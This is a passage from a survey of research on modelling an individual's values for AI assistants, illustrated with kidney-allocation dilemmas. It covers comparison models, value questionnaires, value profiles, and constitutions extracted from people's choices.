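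| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced answers may be good enough for a system that only makes routine choices. The weights were much less accurate, with errors of 14–24% of the maximum possible. These errors matter more for an explicit model, because its owner is supposed to read the weights. If someone followed their most important priority when undecided, the model would typically overstate that priority's weight by 0.13, where all the weights add up to 1.

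In the second simulation, people could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the system needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014. With forced answers it was still 0.16, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34.

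A person's indecision is informative because it means the options are close. On the analyst's original scale, Ana's choice of B over A shows only that she values a dependent at more than two years of life, while her indecision between D and E suggests a value of about 3⅓ years. This advantage disappeared only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything.

The simulated people had only separable priorities and reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may say "I can't decide" to avoid the effort of deciding. The gains could also be smaller if the system asked questions at random.

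An assistant that accepts the answer still has to decide what to do. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent barely affected how fast the system learned, but the difference could matter a lot when the system acts. If Ana doesn't care which of two identical boxes the hospital uses to transport a kidney, the assistant can take the cheaper one. If she is torn between two patients, it should probably ask her. The stakes matter too. Wang considers it fine to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. In a graver case, the assistant can't tell from a record of Ana's indecision which option she would choose if she thought it over.

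### Asking for the priorities first

Tom could have told the analyst that he wants an even split. Flanigan and Si propose a method called priority-aware learning that is based on this idea. A person first describes in their own words what the rule should and shouldn't do, and the system turns each priority into a formula. It then uses comparisons to estimate the weight of each priority, taking into account that some priorities concern the whole rule. After each comparison, it can prompt the person for reasons, add any new priority to the list and reinterpret earlier answers. The person can read and revise the resulting model because its parts are their own priorities.

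Flanigan and Si have not tested this proposal with people. One difficulty is turning words into formulas. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule should save the larger group in as many cases as possible, or that a rule is unacceptable if it ever saves the smaller group. The person may not know which they mean. Flanigan and Si suggest that the system keep several versions and ask the person which they mean when the difference would affect a decision.

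The method also can't find every weight. Once Tom has mentioned the even split, the analyst knows it matters to him, but his answers about single kidneys don't show how much. Flanigan and Si limit the method to weights that comparisons can reveal, so Tom's case needs questions about whole rules. These are easy to ask about two kidneys. With 20 kidneys, there are more than a million ways to divide them between the hospitals, so the analyst would have to decide which few to show him.

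Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to asking people about their values, because what people say is behaviour too. Tom may say he wants an even split because he does, because he wants to sound fair, or because he has misjudged himself. To infer his values from this statement, the analyst has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants, at least on this subject. That is a much more natural assumption than most of those in inverse reinforcement learning, but it isn't always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

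## Kidney-allocation studies: fitting models to choices and asking people why

Ana's dilemma comes from studies in which well over a thousand people chose between imaginary kidney patients. Some researchers fitted models to the choices and others asked people to explain them, so we can compare the two methods on the same task.

A precursor to the kidney studies used an online experiment called the Moral Machine, in which people judged whether a self-driving car should harm its passengers or pedestrians in dilemmas resembling the trolley problem. In 2018 Richard Kim and others used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as the pedestrians' ages. They estimated the group's weights and each individual's together, which lets a model fill gaps in one person's answers with what is typical of the group. Keswani and colleagues note that this model added up weighted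 differences between the options, and that models of this type have done poorly on difficult dilemmas.

For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman and others had 289 people compare eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026) by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Age generally mattered more than drinking, but people could still prefer a 70-year-old if the 30-year-old drank heavily and had had cancer.

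Kidney allocation suits this research for several reasons. It is a real decision, and computers already help match kidneys with patients. A few numbers can describe a patient, and people disagree because they have to weigh medical facts against social ones. There is also no correct answer to check a model against, and Cousins and colleagues argue that in such a domain users need to be able to understand and evaluate the model.

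Later teams reused questions and data from earlier studies, and Vincent Conitzer, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote most of the studies in this section. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Edit each fact, then compare

The analyst had to correct Ana's scale for dependents by hand. The two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues can learn such a scale from choices. For each feature, it fits an editing function that turns a raw value, such as two dependents, into points. A flat function means the person ignores the feature, a single step means only passing a threshold matters, a curve that levels off means diminishing returns, and a straight line means the feature has an ordinary weight.

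The second stage is fixed in advance. In the main version, the model adds up each patient's points and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. A patient's total is

$$s = h_1(\text{years}) + h_2(\text{dependents}) + \dots$$

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the editing functions. Other comparison steps are possible. One is tallying, which counts how many features favour each patient and ignores by how much.

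If we keep the analyst's original weights for Ana (0.6 for years and 0.4 for dependents) but score dependents only by whether a patient has any, B's total rises from 0.44 to 0.64, while A's stays at 0.36. With score differences multiplied by 10, as before, the chance that Ana picks B rises from 69% to 94%.

The new model has the right form, but it gives dependents too much weight. A weight of 0.4 now makes having dependents worth 13⅓ years, while Ana says it is worth five. An algorithm that learns from her choices has to find both the position of the step and its height. To find the height, it needs cases in which a patient without dependents would gain about five years more than one with dependents, because her choice changes around that difference.

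The model can also edit one feature differently depending on the value of another. For example, someone might care about extra years only when a patient has no dependents.

### The axioms behind the model

Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from five axioms about how the probability of a choice behaves:

1. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference. If Ana picks B over A 73% of the time, she picks A over B 27% of the time.
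2. Comparisons form chains. The probability of choosing one patient over a third follows from the probabilities of choosing the first over the second and the second over the third.
3. Every degree of preference occurs. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient whom the person would pass over with exactly that probability.
4. Features act separately. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
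5. Features act separately once certain others, called the context, are held fixed. This is a weaker alternative to the fourth axiom.

Cousins and colleagues prove from the first three axioms that every patient has a score and that the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores, following an S-shaped curve. The Bradley–Terry model uses one such curve. If Ana picks one patient over a second 73% of the time, and the second over a third 73% of the time, the model predicts that she will pick the first over the third 88% of the time. The fourth axiom splits the score into one part for each feature, and the fifth lets those parts depend on the context.

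These axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they still exclude some ways of deciding. Consider someone who tallies three features.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Years on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 4 |

F beats G on years gained and dependents, G beats H on years gained and waiting time, and H beats F on dependents and waiting time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The axioms also exclude certainty, because the S-shaped curve approaches 0% and 100% but never reaches them, so Ana's ban on bribes would need a separate filter.

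Cousins and colleagues accept that real people sometimes break the axioms, which describe the process a person would ideally follow. They leave open whether an AI system should match that ideal or the process people actually use.

### How well the model predicts individuals

The real choices came from a 2024 study by Kyle Boerstler and others, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which people judged 60 pairs of patients a day over ten days. Cousins and colleagues removed repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks. This left about 383 answers from each of 15 people in the first part of the study and about 330 from each of 40 people in the second. Patients in the first part had four features: dependents, decades of life gained, daily drinks and past crimes. Patients in the second had five, including time on the waiting list and obesity.

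Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and the rest for testing. They compared the two-stage model with ten others. The table gives average accuracy for some of these models.

| Model | First part | Second part | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
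| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model and the weighted sum predict about equally well. Accuracy varied by five or six percentage points around these averages, so a one-point difference means little. The results show that a readable model of one person can predict about as well as an opaque one, but not that people use the rules the model finds.

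The rules are still informative. For one participant, the model treated the difference between having no dependents and having one as large, and the difference between one and two as much smaller. Extra decades of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and past crimes hardly mattered. The model predicted 78% of this person's test answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. Nobody asked the participant whether the description was right, and Cousins and colleagues say that the model's readability still needs testing with users.

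The researchers could check the rules for five simulated deciders because they had written those rules themselves. Suppose A and B have each waited three years and neither has a criminal record. Each decider would choose between them as follows.

| Decider | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One point for the larger gain in years, one for having dependents, one for waiting over six years, then random noise | Tied before the noise |
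| 2 | Prefer a patient with dependents, then the larger gain, then the longer wait | B |
| 3 | Add the rounded-down logarithm of years gained, the number of dependents, and one point for waiting at least five years | B |
| 4 | Compare the rounded-down logarithms of years gained, then dependents, then waiting time | B |
| 5 | Tally the features that favour each patient | Tied, so random |

The logarithms represent diminishing returns. Deciders 3 and 4 treat gains of 8 and 12 years as equal because the natural logarithms of both numbers round down to 2.

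Each decider judged 1,000 pairs. For decider 1, the model found the steps at one dependent and at six years of waiting, neither of which was easy to see in the logistic regression or the decision tree. It also predicted better than the main alternatives for every decider except the fifth. That exception makes sense because the fifth decider's tally counts narrow and wide leads equally, while the fitted model adds up differences in points. The test shows that the method can recover several kinds of rule when a decider follows them consistently and answers hundreds of questions.

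### The same question on different days

Fitting a model to a person's past choices assumes that the person would still make them. Boerstler and others tested this by including the same six pairs twice a day throughout their study. Many people changed their answers to the harder pairs, and those who found a pair more difficult tended to give less stable answers. Each part of the study had fewer than 50 participants.

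Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, typically about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three with valid answers. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, each patient described by eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, the features split four against four.

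On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six presentations would do so about 34% of the time, rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the most common one. The 20% rate on the least stable pair is therefore more than half the rate expected from guessing.

People changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that the choice was close, when they used more features, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide. To see whether people's priorities also changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often a person's models agreed on new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Each model estimated eight weights from only 60 answers, so some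 of the disagreement must be estimation error.

Keswani and colleagues then divided people by whether their answers and their fitted models were more stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied more and more on their most important feature. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut. The 153 who were unstable on both used many features and kept changing the weight they gave to each.

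Models that used the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on this unstable group than on the stable group. Some of that gap is unavoidable. If Ana gives her less common answer to a question 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the same answer can be right at most 80% of the time.

For the unstable group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over later sessions. A real change of priorities or growing fatigue could cause this, but constant random noise would not. An assistant should adapt to a change in Ana's priorities but not to her fatigue, and it may not be able to distinguish the two from her choices alone. The study covered about a week, so it doesn't show how values change over years.

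### What twenty people said about their choices

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people between January and July 2024 to learn the reasons that choice data leave out. They asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which facts about a patient should and shouldn't count, then explained their choices in three pairs. The first pair was a dilemma built from two features the participant had called relevant. The other two were pairs on which Boerstler's participants had often changed their minds. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

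Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached the five to ten years that a patient can expect to live on dialysis. Others ignored small differences, including one who disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on years of life instead.

When a choice was hard, several people relied on one prominent feature. One put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Others awarded points. One participant counted three advantages for the first patient and two for the second, then added that dependents and years of life deserved more weight, which made the tally closer to a weighted sum.

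Participants could also consider the same fact for different reasons. Some considered a patient's drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Two people who gave drinking the same weight could therefore disagree about a patient who had stopped years ago. A fitted weight would not show this difference unless the questions included such a patient.

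Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while discussing it. One had said a patient's capacity to work after the transplant should not count, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgments. Some wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their choice.

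A standard survey records only the patients' features and the final choice, so it misses all of this. Suppose Ana counts every dependent during the first half of a survey, then decides that it only matters whether a patient has any. A single model fitted to all her answers would give a second dependent an intermediate weight that she never gave it. If the survey leaves out the dependents' ages, and she imagines small children in one case and teenagers in another, her answers will look inconsistent even though her values haven't changed.

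Interviews also have weaknesses. Three comparisons are too few to test whether someone follows a stated rule, and people may invent reasons when asked for them. Keswani and colleagues also found that many participants, when asked to describe their strategy, mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. An explicit value model has to record the two separately, because Ana may want her assistant to follow her view of how decisions should be made.

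### Language models on the same task

Instead of fitting a model to Ana, a hospital could ask a language model to choose for her. Dickerson and colleagues gave questions from the earlier kidney studies to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed with most people in easy cases but often disagreed with them when the features favored different patients. Newer models may behave differently.

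Some models behaved as if they had strict priorities. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the other facts. Such priorities could depend on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when the prompt included their earlier answers, but reversed the order when it did not. Swapping the order of the two patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice in 5 of 14 pairs.

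The language models' answers also varied less than people's. In those 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the language models. Dickerson and colleagues consider this a fair comparison because a hospital would put its questions to one system repeatedly. But the human figure measures disagreement between people, not whether each person was unsure, so it is of little help in deciding how to model Ana.

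Another of their experiments, more relevant to modeling one person, used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. The researchers showed eight language models 20 of each person's decisions and asked them to predict the other 20. They also fitted two simple models to the 20 decisions shown.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language models, without examples | 54–64% |
| Language models, with 20 examples | 51–64% |
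| Decision tree fitted to the 20 examples | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to the 20 examples | 82% |

Four of the eight language models did worse with the examples than without them, even though much simpler methods could extract useful information from those examples. At least for language models of that generation, putting Ana's past decisions in a prompt would have been a poor substitute for fitting a model to those decisions.

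After further training on 30 decisions from each of the 132 people, the language model Qwen-3-14B predicted the remaining decisions with 77% accuracy, up from 58%. But this training pooled everyone's answers, so the model learned what people in the group tend to choose, not what any one of them values.

### Where choices and explanations agree, and where they clash

The interviews and the fitted models both suggest that some people use thresholds. Interviewees said that having any dependents mattered more than the number, and fitting the two-stage model to the choices of someone who had never been interviewed produced nearly the same rule. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that people's rules differ in form as well as in weights, which is a reason to model each person separately.

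The two methods are harder to reconcile on how many features matter. At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants in their repeated-question study to rate how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted models among people with stable answers. These people's choices seemed to depend on very few features, but they reported using more. The evidence is weak, because the difference between groups was borderline significant and did not appear in people's rankings of the features or their written descriptions.

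People may overestimate how much they take into account. But some interviewees wanted certain features to serve only as tie-breakers, and a tie-breaker rarely decides a choice between two randomly generated patients. Such a feature would have a fitted weight close to zero even if the person had described its role accurately. A model that dropped the feature would still predict the person's choices well, but it would omit something they care about.

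The interviews also reveal rules that the two-stage model cannot represent. One participant gave waiting time more weight in one pair than in another because the patients in that pair were more alike in other respects. The fitted model calculates each patient's total without using the other patient's features, so it cannot adjust the weight in this way or apply the rule that small differences don't count.

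Another difficulty is that a fitted model gives exact weights, which people may not be able to do themselves. Keswani and colleagues showed their interviewees descriptions of five ways to decide, and many said that giving weights to features was closest to their own. When asked for the weights, they could say which features mattered more but not by how much.

Interviewees described rules that do not fit a weighted sum, yet a weighted sum predicted people's choices about as well as the two-stage model. The design of the questions may explain much of this mismatch. Patients in the first part of Boerstler's study had zero, one or two dependents, so assuming a linear effect of dependents could cause only small errors. Most pairs were also random, and in many random pairs any sensible rule would clearly favor the same patient.

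Both models rank B above A, but a few carefully chosen questions would show which of them describes Ana. Suppose one patient would gain 10 years and has one dependent, and another would gain 9 years and has four. Ana's rule scores them 15 and 14, so she would choose the first. The analyst's original weighted sum scores them 0.40 and 0.67, so it ranks the second higher.

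## Value questionnaires and written value profiles

An assistant that answers Ana's mail or advises her on a job offer needs a description of her values that applies across different decisions. A model of how she allocates kidneys is little use for either task. Psychologists have worked on such descriptions for decades. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, the model they use most widely is Shalom Schwartz's.

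Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values, such as security and benevolence, that people in all cultures recognise. A 2012 revision divides the same range of values into 19 narrower ones, splitting benevolence, for instance, into caring and dependability. Researchers have tested the theory in over 80 countries, though *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports inconsistent results in China.

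### Nineteen values in a circle

The main claim of Schwartz's theory is that values form a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, so one act can serve both, but an act that serves one value tends to work against the values on the opposite side. If Ana gives up a well-paid job to look after her mother, she acts on caring and dependability at the expense of achievement and power. The circle has four broad regions. Self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature) lies opposite self-enhancement (status, wealth and success), and openness to change lies opposite conservation (security, tradition and conformity).

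This structure holds better in some countries than in others. In most countries, values that focus on other people oppose values that focus on oneself. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* found that the opposition between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in more economically developed countries.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures the 19 values with 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. One description is "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar they are to each person described, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me).

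Some people agree with almost everything, so analysts centre the scores. They average a person's ratings for each value and subtract the person's average across all values. Suppose Ana rates the three statements about caring 6, 6 and 5, an average of 5.7, and her overall average is 4.3. Her centred score for caring is +1.4. Ben rates the same statements 4, 5 and 4, but his overall average is only 3.0, so his centred score is +1.3. Each person's centred scores add up to zero, so nobody can score high on every value.

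The profile cannot represent a decision rule, a trade-off rate or a prohibition. Ana and Ben have almost the same score for caring, yet they disagree about patient C, who has five dependents. The scores are also imprecise. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports reliabilities from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers about a value.

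The scores predict behaviour better for some values than for others. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* describes an early comparison in which tradition was strongly related to the behaviour that expresses it, while security was only marginally related to its corresponding behaviour. The same value can also mean different things in different places. For example, people in Turkey consider equality as important as people elsewhere do, but attach less importance to gender equality.

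Values seem to affect behaviour mainly through people's attitudes to particular options. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes an experiment in which participants chose between two courses of action that expressed different values. Participants' values predicted their choices, but had no further effect once the researchers controlled for how attractive each participant found the options. An assistant that knows only a user's value scores therefore still has to guess what the user thinks of each option. Some of the research also relies on people's reports of their own behaviour, which may match their values better than their actual behaviour does.

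### Picking the values that matter for a question

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested whether language models can use these profiles when they give advice. From the questionnaires of 959 Americans, they selected 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each of the 19 values that could rank highest. They had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which values from different regions of the circle conflict. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to chatbots, only 92 asked for personal advice, but 23 of those involved such a conflict.

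In one of the dilemmas, someone is offered a six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors. Accepting would mean leaving a sister who has just had twins and three elderly neighbours who rely on this person for help with medication and lifts.

Most of the 19 values have little to do with this question, so the system picks two. A language model first rates the relevance of each value to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

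$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

where *u* is the person's centred score for value *v* and *r* is its relevance, and steers the advice towards the two values with the highest products. The person in this example strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and power over resources. Dependability matters moderately to them and caring about as much as their average value. With invented numbers that fit this description, the selection works like this:

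| Value | Profile score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Power over resources | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Societal security | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

The system picks achievement and self-direction. Power over resources has the third-highest score but ranks fourth because it is only partly relevant. The prompt contains the names and definitions of the two selected values. It also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores, here just societal security, with an instruction to give them lower priority. The model advised this person to stay at home when it had no profile, but recommended the residency when the prompt included the two selected values.

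Taken literally, the formula fails for people who score below their own average on every relevant value. Their products for those values are all negative, so the formula selects two irrelevant values, whose products are zero. Restricting the choice to relevant values would fix this.

### Does the model follow the profile?

Besides prompting, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried two ways of changing the model itself. For each selected value, activation steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal signals as it generates text. LoRA-DPO trains a small set of extra weights for each value, using pairs of answers in which only one expresses the value.

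The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and produced about 20,000 answers for each method that used information about the person. A second language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The match in the table is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own scores, which is 1 if both put the values in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. Another language model rated the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

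| What the model received | Match with profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-DPO and two values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.4 |
| Activation steering and two values in the prompt | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| LoRA-DPO alone | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Two values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
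| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |

The full profile contains more information than the two selected values but gave a worse match. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the less relevant values dilute the ones that matter. Long lists may also cause misreadings. When the prompt included the full profile, the model's answer about the residency described "face-to-face relationships" as one of the person's lower priorities. The model seems to have misread "face", Schwartz's label for the value of protecting one's public image.

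The two-value prompt seems to outperform the full profile mostly because it lists low-priority values, rather than because it is shorter. In a smaller test, removing that list reduced the match from 0.36 to 0.30, about the level of the full profile.

Using two values also scored higher than using the full profile on Qwen3-8B (0.54 against 0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.35 against 0.21). All three models are modest by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might pick out the relevant values from the full profile without help.

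The models were hardest to steer towards self-enhancement values. For people whose top value was dominance, the match was 0.04 with the full profile and 0.41 with the best method. For people who put nature first, it was 0.42 and 0.61. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' default tendency to be caring and cautious interferes with the steering. If so, ambitious users will get advice that fits them less well than charitable users will.

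Stronger steering also lowered the ratings for logic, particularly when the target values focused on the self. Part of this drop may reflect a bias against those values in the language model used as a judge. Human readers rated the strongest method's answers 3.9 for logic on average, while the model rated them 3.4.

People could barely detect the steering. Fifty-one participants rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The selected values averaged 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in answers to the two-value prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test the stronger methods this way. They also chose not to measure alignment by asking users whether an answer reflected their values, since people's opinions of an answer also depend on its other qualities. So we don't know whether the owners of these profiles would have wanted the advice, as someone who puts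 achievement first might still want to stay and help with the twins.

### Profiles written in ordinary language

Questionnaires take time to fill in. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to read some of a person's existing ratings, such as whether various comments are toxic, and write a short description of values that would explain them. A second model, the decoder, uses the description to predict how the person will rate other items. Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

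To measure how much information a profile contains, they compared this decoder with one that knows nothing about the person:

$$I = \overline{-\log_2 p(\text{rating} \mid \text{item})} \;-\; \overline{-\log_2 p(\text{rating} \mid \text{item, profile})}$$

Here *p* is the probability the decoder assigned to the rating the person chose, and the bars denote averages over many ratings. Suppose the decoder assigns Ana's actual ratings a probability of 50% without any information about her, which is a loss of 1 bit per rating. With her profile, the probability rises to 70% and the loss falls to 0.51 bits, so the profile provides 0.49 bits. With her earlier ratings instead of the profile, the probability rises to 75%, so those ratings provide 0.58 bits. The profile therefore preserves about 83% of the usable information in her earlier ratings.

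In the four largest datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70% of the information. Profiles written by two smaller models did not significantly improve predictions on one of these datasets, a set of toxicity ratings. Demographic details generally helped little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation made them more informative than the profiles. Combining profiles with demographics usually gave the best predictions.

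A profile can predict well without being specific to one person. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. These group profiles worked about as well as individual ones for the opinion survey and the toxicity ratings, but lost much more information for hate speech. The ratings came from existing datasets, so the raters never saw their profiles and could not say whether they recognised themselves in them.

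### Principles extracted from choices

A free-text profile can be vague about what someone should do. Inverse constitutional AI produces a list of instructions instead. It reverses constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic in which a language model uses a written list of principles, the constitution, to judge which of two answers is better. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choices and look for the constitution:

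$$\max_{c} \ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c$$

The original choices are *p*ₒ, and *p*ₘ(*c*) are the choices that language model *M* makes when it follows constitution *c*. The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair of answers and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
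2. The software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and says which answer it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The software discards principles that rarely apply or don't help to reproduce the choices, and keeps the best *n*.

The resulting constitution can change how a model judges answers. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices, so that the answer most people disliked counted as preferred. By default, GPT-4o's judgments matched 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution extracted from 65 reversed choices, they matched 66% of new ones. The same method can produce a personal constitution from one user's choices.

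Many of the suggested principles are too specific to be useful. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found one that favoured answers about the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They revised the algorithm to favour more general principles. When they generated choices from five known principles, the extracted constitutions reproduced 92–94% of new choices. On real choices between chatbot answers, constitutions from the original and revised algorithms all reproduced about 61%. A constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, reproduced 57%, so the extracted principles explained very little of people's real choices.

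### Different principles, equal accuracy

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that more than one constitution can fit the same choices. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, for example, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini to extract constitutions from the same set of choices between chatbot answers. The two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices but contained quite different principles. DeepSeek's favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern or stayed in character, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice about cash flow.

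Clifford and colleagues chose this pair because the two accuracies were very close, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are. The two constitutions could also have predicted different choices correctly. Still, if both came from Ana's choices, she could reasonably ask which of them described her, and she couldn't determine that from the accuracy figures.

Even a single constitution doesn't specify how to combine its principles. Suppose Ana's favours the patient who would gain more years, the patient who has waited longer, and the patient with dependents. Patient A would gain more years and has waited longer than patient B, but only B has dependents. A majority vote among the principles gives A the kidney. But if the principle about dependents has best predicted Ana's choices, a rule that follows the most accurate principle gives it to B.

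Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters. A language model given the whole constitution agreed with a majority vote of the same principles on 73% of choices, against 50% expected by chance. A method that rewrote weak principles and removed bad ones raised this to 78%. Language models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with about 81% when a single model repeated the task. Ana's approval of a constitution therefore does not mean that she approves of any particular way of applying it.

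### Asking for reasons

One remedy is to ask people why they made their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbot answers both ask what this means, and an annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator's written explanation is that the shorter answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. Without that explanation, an algorithm might conclude that the annotator likes detail.

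Bell and colleagues wrote a constitution with half of its principles taken from explanations like this and half from people's general statements about how AI should behave. When they compared it with a constitution extracted from choices alone, 41 of 51 participants preferred the new one for personal use. This doesn't show that the explanations helped, because all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those themes were much more common in the general statements than in the explanations. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time. They agreed with both sets about equally and found the principles from choices alone slightly fairer.

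Explanations narrow down what a choice could mean, but Bell and colleagues accept that several constitutions may still fit equally well. Their constitution also combines the views of many people, whereas values cards come from interviews with one person at a time.

### Values or surface features

When a person's choices fit several explanations, which one an AI system acts on depends on the system's own tendencies. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. An assistant could infer that the patient wants to make informed decisions, or that they like family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of inference language models make.

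Each test began with 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In every choice, a value was paired with a surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a formal AI system that served universalism over an informal one that served justice. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose an informal system that served universalism or a formal one that served justice.

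Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, and every model scored below 50%. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition. Telling the models to look for the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, possibly because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

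A low-scoring model isn't necessarily wrong, because the value and the surface feature predict the user's choices in the examples equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. In their checks with human participants, they told people the user's values in advance, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%. Language models given the same information were highly accurate too. For these models at least, Ana would do better to state her values in the prompt than to let the assistant infer them from her past choices.

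## Studies in which people check and correct a model of their values

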